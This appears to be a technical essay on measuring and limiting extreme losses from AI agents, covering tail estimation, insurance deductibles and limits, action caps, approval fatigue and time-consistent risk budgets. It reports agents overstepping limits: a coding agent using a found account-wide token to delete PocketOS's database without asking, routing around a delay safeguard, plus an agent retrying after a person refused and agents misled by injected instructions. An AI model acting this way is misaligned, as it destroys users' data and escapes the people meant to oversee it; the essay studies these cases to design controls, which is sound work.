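Many AI evaluations rate how bad a failure is on a fixed scale. *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark for robots and other agents that act in physical surroundings, averages two language models' ratings from 1 to 10. The ratings seem to put hazards in a sensible order. In a check of 30 pairs of hazards, people agreed with the order 93% of the time.

Ranking losses correctly does not determine how heavy their tail is in dollars. Suppose raters give a 10, the maximum score, to every payment error above $1 million. If each of those errors became 100 times as large, the accounts-payable agent's average loss per action would rise from $3 to about $12, but every score would stay the same. Because the scores have a maximum, their tail is bounded even if the tail of the dollar losses is not.

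Below the maximum score, the same distribution of scores can produce different tails in dollar losses, depending on how much loss each point represents. Suppose each additional point makes a score ten times as rare. If each point also means ten times the loss, the dollar losses have a tail index of 1 up to the top of the scale. If each point doubles the loss, the index is 3.3. If each point adds $10,000, the losses are exponential and have no heavy tail.

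The same problem affects *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026), which scored the errors of 21 models on 10,000 factual questions from 0 to 4. Wang borrows a measure from earthquake science, called b, that describes how much rarer errors become with each point of severity. If each point meant ten times the harm, b would be the tail index. Based on human ratings, b ranged from 0.72 to 1.27, so the average harm would be infinite for models with b of 1 or less and finite for the rest. If each point meant 100 times the harm, every index would be half as large, and all the averages would be infinite. Wang acknowledges that a bounded scale cannot support claims about a heavy tail in the strict sense, and uses "heavy tail" to mean that higher scores become rarer more slowly than an exponential curve would predict.

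Scores can still show that models with the same error rate make errors of different severity. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6% of the questions wrong, but DeepSeek's b was 0.66 and Ministral's was 1.12, so a larger share of DeepSeek's serious errors were at the top of the scale. With AI judges, Wang found 31 such pairs among the 210 possible. (A higher count of 85 relies on human ratings, but people rated only about 35 answers from each of 15 models.)

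Extrapolation worked badly even within the scale. Wang used errors on easy questions to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 for only four of the 21 models and too low for the other 17. A company that tests its agent on routine invoices could underestimate its losses on unusual ones in the same way.

The choice of threshold also reversed the conclusion. With Wang's usual method, larger models had heavier tails, and the correlation between size and b was −0.56. With a fixed threshold of 1.5, the correlation was +0.84, so larger models had lighter tails.

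### How to spot a false finding about the tail

Zhou tested whether two language models could have the same average toxicity and the same expected shortfall in the worst 10% of completions but different values of ξ. If so, the shape of the tail would add information to those simpler measures. Four open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters each completed 30,000 prompts from a collection designed to provoke offensive text, and a classifier estimated the probability that each completion was toxic.

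Before the full runs, Zhou fixed five conditions that a comparison has to meet:

| Condition | What Zhou required |
|---|---|
| Equal averages | The 95% interval for the difference is within ±0.10 |
| Equal expected shortfalls | The 95% interval for the difference is within ±0.20 |
| Enough data | At least 500 completions above the threshold for each model |
| A good fit | A standard test does not reject the generalized Pareto curve |
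| A stable estimate | ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves up or down by two percentage points |

The first two conditions require evidence that the models are practically equal, since failing to find a difference may only mean that the sample is small. For a pair of models that meets all five conditions, Zhou reports a difference in tail shape only if the two intervals for ξ do not overlap and the estimates differ by more than 0.10.

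The protocol caught three false findings. The first came from a pilot with 2,000 prompts, in which adding random noise to one model's input appeared to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. The curve passed the test of fit, but only 100 completions in each condition were above the threshold. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, so nearly all of the apparent effect was chance.

The second false finding arose because toxicity probabilities cannot exceed 1 and many of the worst completions scored just below that limit. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, the ξ estimates for the four models were 0.9 to 1.2, which would indicate extremely heavy tails, but the curve failed the test of fit for three of them. Raising the threshold to the 99th percentile changed the estimate for one model, Mistral-Nemo, from 1.21, which implies an infinite average, to −1.01, which implies a strict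 maximum.

Zhou then converted each probability s to log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. The curve now fitted all four models at the 99th percentile, with ξ between −0.18 and 0, so the tails were light. The conversion corrects the statistical problem but does not recover the real harm. A different conversion could give a different ξ, and Zhou does not claim this one is the best.

The third false finding appeared when Zhou compared the models at five thresholds. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B seemed to have different tails only at the 97th percentile, where their estimates of ξ differed by 0.14 and the intervals did not overlap. An analyst who used only that threshold could have published the difference as a finding. But Qwen's estimate varied so much between thresholds that a gap of this size could easily be noise.

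None of the six pairs of models passed. This is weak evidence that their tails are the same, because only one pair was similar enough on the other measures to compare. Its gap was 0.095, just under the required 0.10, and the protocol detects a true gap of 0.10 only 46% of the time. Zhou also chose the final threshold after seeing the data, though no pair passed at any of the five thresholds.

A second measure of severity, based on how improbable the text was under another language model, failed the test of fit for every model. The protocol has therefore rejected false findings on real data, but so far it has confirmed true ones only in simulations.

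For a company setting a budget, the last three conditions matter most, because they apply to a single estimate as well as to a comparison. The accounts-payable agents would take more than two years to produce 500 losses above $10,000. Until then, the company could calculate its budget for several plausible tail indexes and use the highest figure it can afford.

### Training an agent to avoid extreme losses

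Some researchers use fitted tails to change an agent's behavior as well as to measure it. In reinforcement learning, a program improves its decision rule, or policy, by trial and error. Safety constraints usually limit the average harm a policy causes, which allows occasional disasters. In *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) limit a high quantile of the harm instead. At each stage of training, they fit a generalized Pareto curve to the harms above the average, calculate the quantile from it, and adjust the policy to keep that quantile below the limit. They also train the policy more often on the most extreme outcomes. In their experiments, this led to fewer violations than other methods and similar task performance.

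The method is justified for high thresholds, but the average is a low one. Limiting a quantile also does not limit the losses beyond it, and value at risk has the same weakness when used as a charge.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, trained a neural network to minimize expected shortfall, which does count those losses. They tested it on hedging, where a trader offsets the risk of one investment with others. In normal markets, networks trained with a fitted tail behaved much like those trained on the raw losses, but they lost less in extreme markets. Their method goes back to the raw losses when no threshold gives an acceptable fit.

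Their way of estimating ξ would not suit the accounts-payable agent. It uses the average and variance of the excesses:

estimated ξ = 1/2 − (average excess)² / (2 × variance)

This estimate of ξ is always below 1/2, so the estimated tail index is always above 2. For the accounts-payable agent, whose true ξ is 2/3, it would give a budget of about $3 million for the yearly target instead of $8.1 million, even with unlimited data. The maximum-likelihood method that Gao and colleagues use does not have this limit.

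## Deductibles, limits and caps for single actions with extreme losses

In April 2026, an AI agent took nine seconds to delete the main database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task, it ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it by deleting the data, without asking anyone. The outage lasted more than 30 hours.

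Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent found an access token on the user's computer that gave access to everything in the customer's account, and used it to send Railway a single deletion command. Deleting the same data through Railway's dashboard would have left 48 hours to undo it, but the API the agent used had no such delay. Railway recovered the data and added the delay to the API. Less than two weeks earlier, on April 13, another customer had lost a database. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told that customer that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent.

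In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away about $450,000 in one transfer. It had bought about $300 worth of a cryptocurrency token to donate to a stranger who asked for help. It then found 52 million tokens in its wallet, mistook them all for the new purchase and sent them, giving about 1,500 times the intended amount. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by the agent's developer (writing as pashpashpash), explains that most of the tokens were an earlier gift, which the agent had lost track of when a crash forced a restart. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) values the transfer at $441,000. The developer had put only $50,000 into the wallet, which did not limit the loss, but a ceiling of $1,000 per transfer would have limited it.

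Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a loss harder to reverse than PocketOS's, in which an agent with access to a production server erased months of work on a finished season.

A count of failures does not show how much damage each one did. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* presents a benchmark that scores the damage an agent does when an attacker misleads it. In a pilot with 80 scenarios, two agents each fell for 20% of the attacks, but one did 89 times as much damage as the other.

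### How insurers divide a loss

An insurance policy usually covers only part of a loss. The buyer bears the first part, called the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest up to a policy limit. If S is the loss, D the deductible and C the limit, the insurer pays

min(max(S − D, 0), C).

*Risk-insurance parity* (2025) notes that property insurance usually has both a deductible and a limit. With a deductible of $5,000 and a limit of $45,000, the insurer pays nothing on a $3,000 loss, $15,000 on a $20,000 loss and $45,000 on any loss of $50,000 or more.

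Deductibles exist partly because small claims cost more to process than they are worth. Arrow's *Uncertainty and Medical Care* proved in 1963 that they are also the best use of a given premium. Suppose a buyer faces either a $2,000 loss or a $50,000 loss, with equal probability. A policy that pays $2,000 either way leaves the buyer with a loss of zero or $48,000. A policy that pays nothing on the small loss and $4,000 on the large one leaves a loss of $2,000 or $46,000. Both policies pay out $2,000 on average, so an insurer that sets premiums by average payments charges the same for both. A buyer who dislikes risk prefers the second because its worst outcome is better. Arrow's proof repeats this exchange until no more cover can move from smaller losses to larger ones, which results in full cover above a deductible.

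Arrow's policy has no upper limit, and the reasons for having one are more specific. According to Martinon, Picard and Raj (2016), in *On the Design of Optimal Health Insurance Contracts*, Raviv (1979) explained upper limits by regulation and by insurers' aversion to large risks. Huberman, Mayers and Smith (1983), in *Optimal Insurance Policy Indemnity Schedules*, point to bankruptcy law, since a company that can lose no more than its assets has little reason to pay for cover beyond them. *Optimal Insurance to Minimize the Probability of Ruin* (2020) finds that the best policy for a buyer who only wants to avoid ruin also has a maximum limit, and that a loss above the limit ruins the buyer.

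The accounts-payable agent's losses have infinite variance, and so do the insurer's payments under any deductible, because a deductible removes only the bottom of each loss. *Variance Contracts* (2020) shows that an insurer that has to keep the variance of its payments down would demand a higher deductible than Arrow's. For these losses no deductible would be high enough, so the insurer would need a limit.

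### The same layers for an agent

A company can treat its agent's actions in a similar way. It lets actions with little at stake pass without review, charges those in the middle to the budget, and blocks those at the top or sends them to a person. For the accounts-payable agents, with boundaries at $5,000 and $50,000, the layers of loss before any controls are:

| Part of each loss | Treatment of actions with this much at stake | Average loss per day | How often a loss reaches this part |
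|---|---|---|---|
| First $5,000 | Allow | $42,100 | 20 times a day |
| $5,000 to $50,000 | Charge to the budget | $12,200 | 1.8 times a day |
| Above $50,000 | Block or ask a person | $5,700 | every 18 days |

The bottom layer accounts for 70% of the average loss, which is a reason to treat it as a running cost and reduce it with better software rather than review each payment. The company can also charge these losses to the team that runs the agent, which gives the team an incentive to prevent them. Insurers use deductibles for the same purpose.

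An insurer applies the deductible after a loss, when it knows the amount. The program that controls an agent has to decide before the action, so it has to sort actions by the largest loss each could cause. For a payment, that is usually the amount of the payment. A change to a supplier's bank details has no amount attached, so someone has to estimate the loss it could lead to. The ledger must also record the payments that the program allows without counting them against the budget, so that the program can detect a large payment split into small ones.

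*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement without a budget. The program first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then approves low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. Adding a budget reduces the number of actions sent to a person.

### Policy limits and action caps

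A policy limit caps what the insurer pays, while an action cap is a technical restriction that prevents any single action from causing more than a stated loss. Suppose the agent is about to send $1 million to a fraudster, and the company has the policy described above.

| | Total loss | Insurer pays | Company bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy limit only | $1 million | $45,000 | $955,000 |
| Policy limit and a $50,000 action cap | $50,000 | $45,000 | $5,000 |

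Once a loss exceeds the policy limit, the insurer pays the same amount however large the loss is. The company bears the rest, so a company that only buys insurance is still exposed to the heavy tail.

The simplest action cap is a ceiling on transfers, which the bank or payment system enforces. Deletions have no amount to limit, so the usual methods are backups and delays. A backup limits the loss to the work done since the last copy, plus any harm from the interruption. PocketOS got its data back but still lost more than a day of service.

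A delay prevents a loss only if someone notices in time. If people catch 95% of wrongful deletions within Railway's 48 hours, the other 5% still cause their full loss. The delay therefore makes large losses rarer without limiting their size. Abdelwahab summarizes Railway's approach as making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast.

A narrower access token would also have helped PocketOS. Railway offers tokens for a single project, but the one the agent found covered the customer's whole account. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's setup process made the broad token the easiest to create.

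All these measures have to cover every route to the action. Railway already had a 48-hour delay in place when the incident happened, but it didn't help because the agent used an interface without one. Railway (2026) announced on May 1 that a runaway script or an overeager agent could no longer erase data with a single request.

### What a $50,000 cap does for the accounts-payable agent

Suppose the company makes it impossible for any action to lose more than $50,000, so that losses that would have been larger stop at that amount. The average loss per action is

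$1 + $2 × (1 − √(1,000/50,000)) = $2.72,

compared with $3.00 without the cap. The first dollar is the contribution of the first $1,000 of each loss, and the second term covers the part between $1,000 and $50,000. A manager who looked only at averages might decide that a 9% saving was not worth the trouble.

The cap has a far larger effect on the worst runs. Without it, one run in 10,000 loses more than $100,000. With it, a run needs at least three losses to exceed that amount, because two can total at most $100,000. If the losses are independent, the chance of that is about one in 230 million.

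The cap also lowers the budgets. The budget that one run in 10,000 exceeds drops from $100,000 to $50,000. The budget that at least one run in a year has a 1% chance of exceeding drops from $8.1 million to about $81,000. To have a 99% chance of covering the year's total losses, the company needs about $21 million instead of $30 million. This last figure falls by a smaller proportion because it consists mostly of ordinary losses, which the cap does not affect.

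The cap also makes the tail index much less important. With the chance of a loss held at one in 1,000 per action:

| Tail index | Average loss per action, no cap | With cap | Budget that one run in 10,000 exceeds, no cap | With cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.00 | $1.98 | $32,000 | $32,000 |
| 1.5 | $3.00 | $2.72 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| 1.2 | $6.00 | $3.71 | $316,000 | $50,000 |
| 1 | Infinite | $4.91 | $1 million | $52,000 |
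| 0.74 | Infinite | $7.79 | $11 million | $60,000 |

Without a cap, the budget differs by a factor of ten between indexes of 1.2 and 2, which the company could not tell apart with a year of its own data. A cap narrows the range to between $32,000 and $50,000, and even an index of 0.74, which Henderson and colleagues' data on cyber events suggest, raises the budget only to $60,000. The company would therefore gain more from building a cap than from collecting several more years of loss data.

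Setting a maximum loss also makes the entropic charge finite for this agent. With γ at 1/10,000, the charge is about $9.40 per action. It still depends heavily on the maximum loss, but the owner now sets that maximum instead of guessing it.

These results depend on the cap holding. If the cap failed for one large loss in a hundred, the chance of a run losing more than $100,000 would be about one in a million, over 200 times higher than with a perfect cap. The results also depend on the losses from different actions being independent. A single cause that drove all 100 actions to the cap would cost $5 million.

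### Trace-economic underwriting

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses the deductible and limit formula to decide both what to charge for insuring an agent and when to interrupt it. Its method, trace-economic underwriting, combines information about the customer with the trace, which is the record of an agent's tool calls and messages during one run. The customer information matters because a command that is harmless in a test system may be ruinous in a bank.

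The program gives each action a score:

action score = α × (w₁b + w₂u + w₃t + w₄e)

Here α measures irreversibility, b how much the action affects, u how uncertain the agent is, t when in the run the action occurs, and e how clearly the logs would show that the agent caused a loss. The weights w₁ to w₄ differ by type of work. Because α multiplies everything else, an action that changes nothing scores zero. By default, α is 0 for reading, 0.10 for editing a file that keeps its earlier versions, 0.90 for a completed payment and 1.00 for a permanent deletion.

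The score for the whole run, R, is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the average for the worst fifth of actions. The second part keeps a long series of harmless steps from hiding a dangerous one. The program converts R into a probability of failure, p, using an S-shaped curve. The expected insurance claim is then

p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)].

The last factor is the average payment under the deductible and limit if a failure occurs. The customer keeps a share ρ of the loss in addition to the deductible, and v reduces the claim if the logs would be weak evidence of the cause. By default, the deductible is $2,000 or 5% of the value of the assets at risk, whichever is lower. The limit is $5,000 or 80% of that value, whichever is higher.

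Xu and colleagues work through a run in which a coding agent repairs a program and then updates a live database without testing the update first. Eight of its ten actions score zero, the repair scores 0.081 and the database update scores 0.621. They calculate a 22% chance of failure and an expected loss of $6,453. A rule that stops irreversible actions when the chance of failure exceeds 15% would therefore stop the update. But their formula uses the worst fifth of the actions, which is two out of ten, and they included only the worst one. Using both gives a chance of about 13%, so the rule would allow the update.

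In a simulation of 25,000 runs, the method's average error in pricing losses was $569, compared with $17,700 for a single price that depends only on the product. Part of this accuracy is built in, because the simulator generates the traces from the same failure probabilities that the method estimates. On 5,000 real coding runs, the score ranked a failed run above a successful one 64% of the time, when chance would give 50%. A neural network did so 68% of the time, but its scores would be harder to explain to a customer disputing a claim.

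More accurate pricing did nothing to reduce the losses. To reduce them, the program has to intervene before the damage, which it does when

expected loss avoided ≥ cost of intervening.

Xu and colleagues tested this rule on 1,000 real coding runs and measured expected shortfall in the worst 5% of runs.

| Policy | Runs interrupted | Expected shortfall, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing only | None | about $11,000 |
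| Interrupt every dangerous type of tool call | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Follow a panel of AI reviewers | 51.3% | about $3,100 |
| Interrupt when the avoided loss exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |

The last policy cuts expected shortfall by 72% while interrupting far fewer runs than the AI panel. The ranking of the policies is more believable than the percentage, because the runs had already taken place and nobody observed a review preventing a loss. The program instead assigned each run a dollar loss and assumed how much of it a review would have prevented. An expert accepted 295 of 300 proposed labels unchanged, which supports the labeling rules but not the dollar amounts. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and describe the results as evidence about which policies work better, not as final insurance rates.

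Action caps also count for little under the default values. A reversible deletion has an α of 0.70, only 30% below that of a permanent one. In the PocketOS case, a working undo would have prevented most of the loss. Xu and colleagues do tell users to change these values when backups or approval steps make an action easier to reverse.

They also prove that the method can learn to price runs from a limited number of records if the agent has a defined role with fixed permissions, as the accounts-payable agent does but a general-purpose assistant does not. The proof assumes that claims have a maximum, B, and the number of records it requires grows with the fourth power of B. Doubling the maximum claim therefore requires 16 times as many records if trace information reduces the pricing error by the same amount. A policy limit makes an insurer's prices easier to learn, but it does not reduce the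 uncertainty about losses above the limit.

### Losses that no cap can bound

Some actions have no natural ceiling. If the agent emails a customer list or an unreleased design to the wrong person, the loss depends on what the recipient does with it, and no delay or backup helps once someone has read the message. These cases are not rare among security incidents. Xu and colleagues sorted 10,037 public incidents by type of loss, and 93% involved the exposure of private data or secrets. (The database is mainly a record of security breaches, so this does not mean that 93% of agents' mistakes would be of this kind.)

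One response is to give such actions no finite charge. Any finite charge implies that the program should allow the action if the budget is large enough. If nobody has a defensible estimate of the loss, the charge is a guess, but in the ledger it looks like any other number. An infinite charge, or a rule that only a person can approve the action, makes the lack of knowledge explicit. It also prevents an agent from disclosing a secret with budget it saved by being careful elsewhere.

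A related difficulty in insurance is a loss that the insurer and the policyholder can both see but neither can prove. Doherty, Laux and Muermann show that the best contract for such losses has a deductible and an upper limit. A leaked design can cause this kind of loss, since everyone may agree that it hurt the company but be unable to show by how much. The limit makes the loss insurable, but the company would still bear most of a very large one.

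Almost any message could contain a secret, so a strict rule of refusal would send every email to a person. The company can narrow the problem by limiting what the agent can read. An accounts-payable agent needs invoices and payment records but not product designs or the passwords of other systems, and it cannot disclose information it has never had. The company can also limit the later damage from a leaked password or card number by cancelling it within minutes, but it cannot cancel a customer's medical history. Human approval is practical for the smaller group of messages that would send such lasting secrets to an outside recipient.

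### What it costs to ask a person

Xu and colleagues assume that reviewing a financial task costs $220. Reviewing all 20,000 of the accounts-payable agents' daily actions would therefore cost $4.4 million a day, to prevent losses that average $60,000 a day. Reviewing only payments above $50,000 may also cost more than it saves. Losses of that size average about $8,500 a day, so if there are 39 or more such payments a day, reviewing them would cost more than even a perfect reviewer could save. The reason to review them anyway is that the company may be unable to absorb an occasional loss of $1 million or more.

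Reviewers also become less careful when they review too many requests, a problem known as approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a program that asks for more approvals can therefore be less safe. Suppose a reviewer who sees 40 payments a day catches 90% of the bad ones, but one who sees 400 catches only 30%. If the 40 riskiest payments account for half the expected loss, reviewing only those prevents 45% of it, while reviewing all 400 prevents at most 30%.

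Some evidence suggests that users do stop checking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Some reports fit both descriptions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that attackers may deliberately flood reviewers with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

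People who get fewer approval requests do not necessarily decide more carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who wrote their own rules in advance saw fewer requests for actions that went beyond the task than participants using other permission systems, but approved a larger share of them. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead under their rules. The study did not isolate the effect of fatigue, so some users may simply have misunderstood what they were approving.

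Approval is therefore a much weaker control than a technical cap. If reviewers wrongly approve one in five of the accounts-payable agents' bad payments above $50,000, about one run in 50,000 will lose more than $100,000, compared with one in 230 million under a perfect cap. The company can use both by letting a reviewer approve payments above $50,000 and having the bank refuse any above $250,000 without a second, independent check. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that approval requests should show whether the user could reverse the action and warn more strongly when it would be hard to undo.

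An agent may also keep trying after a person refuses its request. One practitioner in that study refused several requests, then watched the agent try another approach and could not tell whether it still respected the limit. Railway now has a command for deleting stored files that requires a person and will not run for an AI agent. But the agent that deleted PocketOS's database in April bypassed Railway's ordinary tools and sent its command directly, using the token it had found. The system that carries out an action therefore has to enforce any rule that reserves that action for people.

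## Actions that are harmless alone and harmful together

An action cap limits the loss from any one action, but some losses take two steps. Suppose an agent reads a file of unreleased prices and later emails a customer. Each step is routine, but together they can put the prices in the email. Reading doesn't count as an action, so it uses none of the budget, but it changes what the email can disclose. A running total stops an agent from splitting a payment to stay under the cap, but it doesn't help here because the two steps don't add to the same total.

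Actions can also make other actions safer. Deleting a database table is dangerous if no copy exists, but a minor matter if the agent has just made one. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for rating the risk of agents' actions, separates the harm an action does directly from the conditions around it, such as whether a backup exists.

These invented figures give the risk of each combination, with the row's step coming first.

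| | No email | Sends an email |
|---|---|---|
| Does not read the file | $0 | $20 |
| Reads the file | $0 | $5,000 |

| | No deletion | Deletes the table |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no backup | $0 | $4,000 |
| Makes a backup | $10 | $210 |

If the company sets a fixed charge for each step, regardless of the other steps, reading and emailing cost $20 in total, which is too low by a factor of 250. A backup and a deletion cost $4,010, which is too high by a factor of 19. With a budget of $1,000, the agent could leak the prices but could never delete the table, even after copying it. It would also have no reason to make the backup, which would use $10 of its budget and leave the charge for the deletion unchanged.

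### Charging for what each action adds

The remedy is to charge each action for the risk it adds to everything done so far:

charge = risk(history and this action) − risk(history alone)

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* also calculates each charge from the full history, but compares the action with its safe default. The email costs $5,000 once the agent has read the file, and the deletion costs $200 after a backup. The charges always add up to the risk of the combination, because each starts where the last one ended.

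The company needs a charge for every possible history, which is difficult because 30 types of action make 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three. It is more practical to record a few facts in the ledger, such as whether the agent has read anything confidential, and base the charges on those. Five yes-or-no facts have 32 combinations, so 30 types of action would need 960 charges. For the accounts-payable agent, the most useful fact is whether a supplier's bank details have changed recently. The ledger has to keep this fact after the run ends, or the agent could change the details in one run and pay the supplier in the next.

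*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) scores pairs of actions by multiplying the sensitivity of the more sensitive resource by the distance between the two resources in the company's hierarchy. Actions on a confidential file in one department and a mail system in another would score high as a pair. But two actions on the same resource score zero, so changing a supplier's bank details and then paying that supplier would score zero if both actions were on the same record. The paper describes the score as a measure of span, not severity, and deals with the type of operation elsewhere.

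A program can also learn which histories are dangerous. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link. Their system is a small neural network that keeps a fixed-size summary of the run. Before each action, it estimates whether the action is harmful and whether the run is drifting toward harm. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds.

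On SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over several steps, the system intervened before the first harmful action in 96% of unsafe runs and raised a false alarm in 4% of safe ones. However, Lin and colleagues trained it on other runs from the same benchmark, and the percentages suggest that the test had only 27 runs of each kind. On ASSE-Security, which they did not use for training and where most dangers are immediate, it intervened early in 35% of unsafe runs. A company could use the system to decide when to call a person but not to set a charge, because it produces an alarm rather than a dollar figure.

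### Why the order changes the charge

The order of actions sometimes changes the risk. An email sent before the agent reads a file cannot leak its contents, and a backup made after a deletion cannot restore what was deleted. Charges based on the agent's previous actions correctly reflect this.

The order can also change the charges when it makes no difference to the risk. Suppose a new supplier sends invoices for $5,000 and $20,000, and there is a 1% chance that the supplier is a fraud and the company loses both payments. With the entropic measure and γ at 1/10,000, the charges are:

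| | Charge for the $5,000 invoice | Charge for the $20,000 invoice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller invoice first | $65 | $995 | $1,060 |
| Larger invoice first | $441 | $619 | $1,060 |

With a budget of $900, the program allows whichever payment comes first and refuses the other.

Insurers have the same problem when they charge each customer for the risk that customer adds. Mango, in *An Application of Game Theory*, works through a method based on the standard deviation of the insurer's losses. Customer X joins first and pays $1,462 for risk, then customer Y joins and pays $117. At renewal, the insurer treats each customer as the last to join, so X's charge falls to $1,376 and the insurer collects $85 less than the method requires for the two together. With a method based on variance, the insurer collects $200 too much.

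Mango's solution is to divide two customers' shared risk equally between them. Applying the same idea to the invoices, by averaging over the two possible orderings, gives charges of $253 and $807. A company could use these figures afterwards to bill the departments that requested the payments. The program can't use them during the run, because when the first invoice arrives, there is no way to tell whether the second will follow.

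### How damage spreads through connected tools

To estimate what a combination of actions could do, the company needs to know which other systems each action can reach. DamageFlow, the benchmark in *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?*, measures this for agents under attack. It gives the agents test versions of email, document, code and tool-registry systems, then compares the state of those systems before and after the agents act. It counts only the changes the agents made, regardless of how they explain them.

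The damage score has four parts: how sensitive the affected resource is, what the action did to it, how far the effects spread, and how much recovery would cost. One kind of attack passes a malicious instruction from agent to agent. Such spread is one reason that counting successful attacks can hide large differences in damage, such as the 89-fold gap between two agents in the pilot. The gap depends on how the score weights its parts, so it does not mean that one agent would lose 89 times as much money.

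The same paper proposes a control called BlastGuard. It works out the fewest permissions the user's request requires, tracks where untrusted text has gone, tries out changes before making them, and keeps a log so that they can be undone. In the pilot, it reduced the damage while the agents kept 87.5% of their performance on harmless tasks. Tracking confidential text in the same way would let a program tell an email that contains the unreleased prices from one that doesn't.

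*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) has a formula for agents that repair online services:

damage = sum over connected services of (share of traffic × chance that the action degrades the service)

The sum covers services up to three connections away. In a pilot, more distant services contributed less than 2% of the average degradation, but this figure does not show how likely the services are to fail together. A small share of the average damage can also include much of the worst damage, as it did for the accounts-payable agent before the $50,000 cap.

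### When a plan contradicts itself

The program has to recalculate risk after every step, and with the usual measures the new result can conflict with the original plan. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example that is easy to adapt to the accounts-payable agent. There is a 10% chance that a supplier disputes a payment. The agent can settle a dispute for $2,000 or contest it, which costs $1,000 with 90% probability and $4,000 with 10% probability. The company measures risk by expected shortfall, here the average cost in the worst 10% of cases.

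| | Risk of settling | Risk of contesting |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | $2,000 | $1,300 |
| After a dispute arises | $2,000 | $4,000 |

Before the run, the worst 10% of cases consist of all the disputes, and contesting them costs $1,300 on average. Once a dispute has arisen, the worst 10% are only the contested disputes that go badly. The company therefore plans to contest but settles when a dispute arises, even though the plan already allowed for everything it has learned. The choice also reverses under value at risk at the 5% level, where the figure for contesting rises from $1,000 before the run to $4,000 once a dispute has arisen.

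This violates time consistency. Settling looks riskier than contesting today, even though it is certain to look no riskier tomorrow, whether or not there is a dispute. With a budget of $1,500, the program would approve the run based on the plan to contest. If a dispute then arose, both options would exceed the budget, and the run would stop halfway.

One solution is to hold the agent to its plan by changing the level as the run unfolds. Once a dispute that had a 10% chance of arising has arisen, the worst 10% of all cases is everything that can still happen, so the agent judges by plain averages and contests. The drawback is that after bad luck, the agent may take risks that nobody starting from that point would accept. In a simulation by Gagne and Dayan, an agent that has drifted to the edge of a lava pit keeps walking along it toward its goal, while one that started there would turn back.

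### Recursive risk measures

The other solution is to work backward from the end of the run:

risk now = one-step risk of (loss in this step + risk at the next step)

The program treats the risk it has calculated for later steps as a loss. After a dispute, settling has the lower risk, at $2,000. Before the run, the program therefore counts each of the worst 10% of cases as a $2,000 loss, and the risk of the whole run is also $2,000. The plan now matches the later choice. A program with a budget of $1,500 would refuse the run at the start.

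Caution can compound from step to step. In another of Gagne and Dayan's examples, an agent using recursive expected shortfall accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of losing 5. For 100 independent actions by the accounts-payable agent, at the one-in-10,000 level and without a cap, recursive expected shortfall is $1.39 million, because each action adds $13,900. Calculating expected shortfall once for the whole run gives about $300,000.

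The recursive figure is sometimes the less cautious one. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) describes a plan whose expected shortfall is unacceptable at the start but acceptable in every situation that can follow one step later. A recursive calculation would accept this plan. Majumdar and Pavone recommend recursive measures for robots but admit that the results are harder to interpret than a single figure for the total cost.

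According to *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026), the average and the worst case are the only coherent measures of the usual kind for which the recursive and single calculations always agree. The two calculations also agree for the entropic measure, which is not coherent. With the $50,000 cap, the entropic charges for the accounts-payable agent's 100 actions total about $940, and adding the margin for a one-in-10,000 chance gives a budget of about $93,000. That budget holds even if the agent chooses its actions as it goes, provided each charge is correct given the history. If the losses are independent, $50,000 would be enough.

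Time consistency alone does little to recommend a plan. Shapiro and Li prove that, under mild conditions, someone can make almost any plan count as time consistent by choosing suitable risk measures for the later steps. The exception is a plan that some alternative beats in every case. A company should therefore ask which risk measure a system uses at each step.

### How Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety works

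Pan and colleagues' system, Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety (TAS), tracks the user's request, everything the agent has observed or produced so far in a run, and the total harm so far. Before an action, TAS generates 200 outputs that the agent might produce for it and scores the harm of each. It averages the 11 highest scores, roughly the worst 5%, and compares the result with the remaining budget.

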